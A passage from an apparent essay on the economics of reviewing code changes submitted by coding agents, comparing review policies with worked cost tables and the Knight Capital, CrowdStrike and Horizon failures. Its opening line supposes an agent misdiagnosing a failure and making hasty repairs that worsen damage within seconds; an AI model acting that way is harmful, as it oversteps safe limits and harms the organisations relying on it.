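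Hurried repairs can increase the damage, as happened when Knight's staff removed the new code from seven servers. An agent that misdiagnosed a failure could do the same within seconds.

### Review before the merge or repair after release

On his blog, The Shape of Code, Derek Jones argues against always checking for defects early. He says that people who promise savings from early detection overlook what detection costs. Some mistakes also appear only when developers combine the parts of a program, and people who will not read a requirements document may be willing to try the finished software. Kent Beck's argument for frequent, small releases supports the same view.

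Coding agents strengthen this case because they increase the number of changes without giving reviewers more time. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests per developer roughly doubled while the share that people reviewed fell. Spending 15 minutes reviewing each pull request would have taken about 5 hours per developer each month in early 2025 and 11 hours in April 2026.

The opposing argument is that late failures can be very damaging and that early results predict them poorly. CrowdStrike had released several updates that used the faulty feature without trouble before it released the one that crashed its customers' computers. Knight's staff noticed their problem almost at once, but the company lost hundreds of millions of dollars before they stopped it, so a policy of repairing quickly would not have helped. Yang and colleagues would also keep human review for all but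 narrow, minor changes.

AI reviewers lower the cost of checking, though by less than their price suggests. Tests by Yang and colleagues found a detection rate of 64.2 percent and a cost of $3.40 per review. Suppose a developer who earns $100 an hour also spends two minutes on each of five comments. The total cost is then equal to about 12 minutes of the developer's time, 10 of which are spent on the comments. If 5 percent of changes contain defects, such a review breaks even when finding a defect early saves about 6 hours, instead of 10. If the model finds only 40 percent of the defects, as it might in a company's private code, the break-even value returns to 10 hours.

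Teams can set different review policies for different kinds of changes. Suppose agents submit 1,000 changes a month, 5 percent of which have defects, and human reviewers spend 15 minutes on each change and find half of the defects. Suppose also that finding a defect early saves 100 hours of work in the 100 changes that handle payments or customer records, but only 2 hours in the other 900.

| Policy | Review time (hours) | Cost avoided (hours) | Net gain (hours) |
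|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Review everything | 250 | 295 | 45 |
| Review only the 100 risky changes | 25 | 250 | 225 |

Reviewing the 900 ordinary changes would take 225 hours and save 45. Under the selective policy, the team would still gain 176 hours if it missed 20 of the risky changes and reviewed 20 ordinary ones instead. These figures leave out the value of reviewing a random sample to learn how reliable the agents are, which is a separate reason to check some ordinary changes.

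A company can also limit damage with a staged release, sending a change to a small group first and waiting before sending it to everyone else. CrowdStrike introduced staged releases for these updates after its failure. They would probably have limited the damage in that case, because the computers crashed soon after they received the file.

Releasing software in stages helps only if a defect causes a recognizable failure while the release is still small. Knight also installed its code in stages, over several days from 27 July, but the orders that triggered the failure did not arrive until 1 August. A defect like the Dalmellington bug could go unnoticed through every stage because its failures looked like users' mistakes.

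### Which changes deserve early scrutiny

The rule favours early review of changes whose failures people cannot undo. A developer can correct a wrong colour on a web page, but a program that permanently deletes customer accounts, sends money abroad or publishes private data may do its full damage the first time it runs. Horizon's false data had far worse consequences. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reports that the Inquiry's chairman saw "a real possibility" of a causal link between Horizon and 13 suicides.

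Changes whose failures are hard to see also deserve attention, because the average number of failures by the time the defect is discovered is 1/*q*. If users recognise one wrong payment in 1,000, the company will have made about 1,000 wrong payments when it learns of the defect, compared with about two if they recognise half of them. Failures are hard to see in calculations that nobody repeats by hand, background jobs and yearly reports. A team can review such a change more carefully or add a check that makes its failures visible, such as an automatic comparison between the amount paid and the amount refunded.

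Shared code is the third obvious candidate. A mistake in a component that 30 programs use can make all of them fail, and developers may have to repair each program that relies on the wrong behaviour. The next table applies the rule to five invented changes at the web shop.

| Change | Chance of a defect | Chance that review finds it | Cost avoided | Average saving per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
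| New colour for a button | 1% | 50% | 0.5 hours | 9 seconds |
| Internal sales report | 10% | 50% | 2 hours | 6 minutes |
| Refund calculation | 5% | 50% | 29 hours | 44 minutes |
| Login component used by 30 programs | 3% | 40% | 150 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Permanent deletion of old accounts | 5% | 50% | 400 hours | 10 hours |

The sales report is the most likely to contain a defect, but it does not justify a 15-minute review. The login component is less than a third as likely to contain one, yet it justifies more than an hour. The possible effects of a change are therefore a better guide to whether it needs review than its length, and a team that sends only large or complicated changes to reviewers may spend much of the reviewers' time on the wrong ones.

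Some dangerous changes do not look dangerous when developers make them. In 2005 Knight's developers moved a counter that an unused routine had once needed, and a reviewer could reasonably have put the change near the bottom of the table. The company could have limited the loss without finding the defect. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not automatically stop trading. Knight bought and sold about $6.65 billion of unwanted shares in 45 minutes, so at the average rate it passed the limit in about one second.
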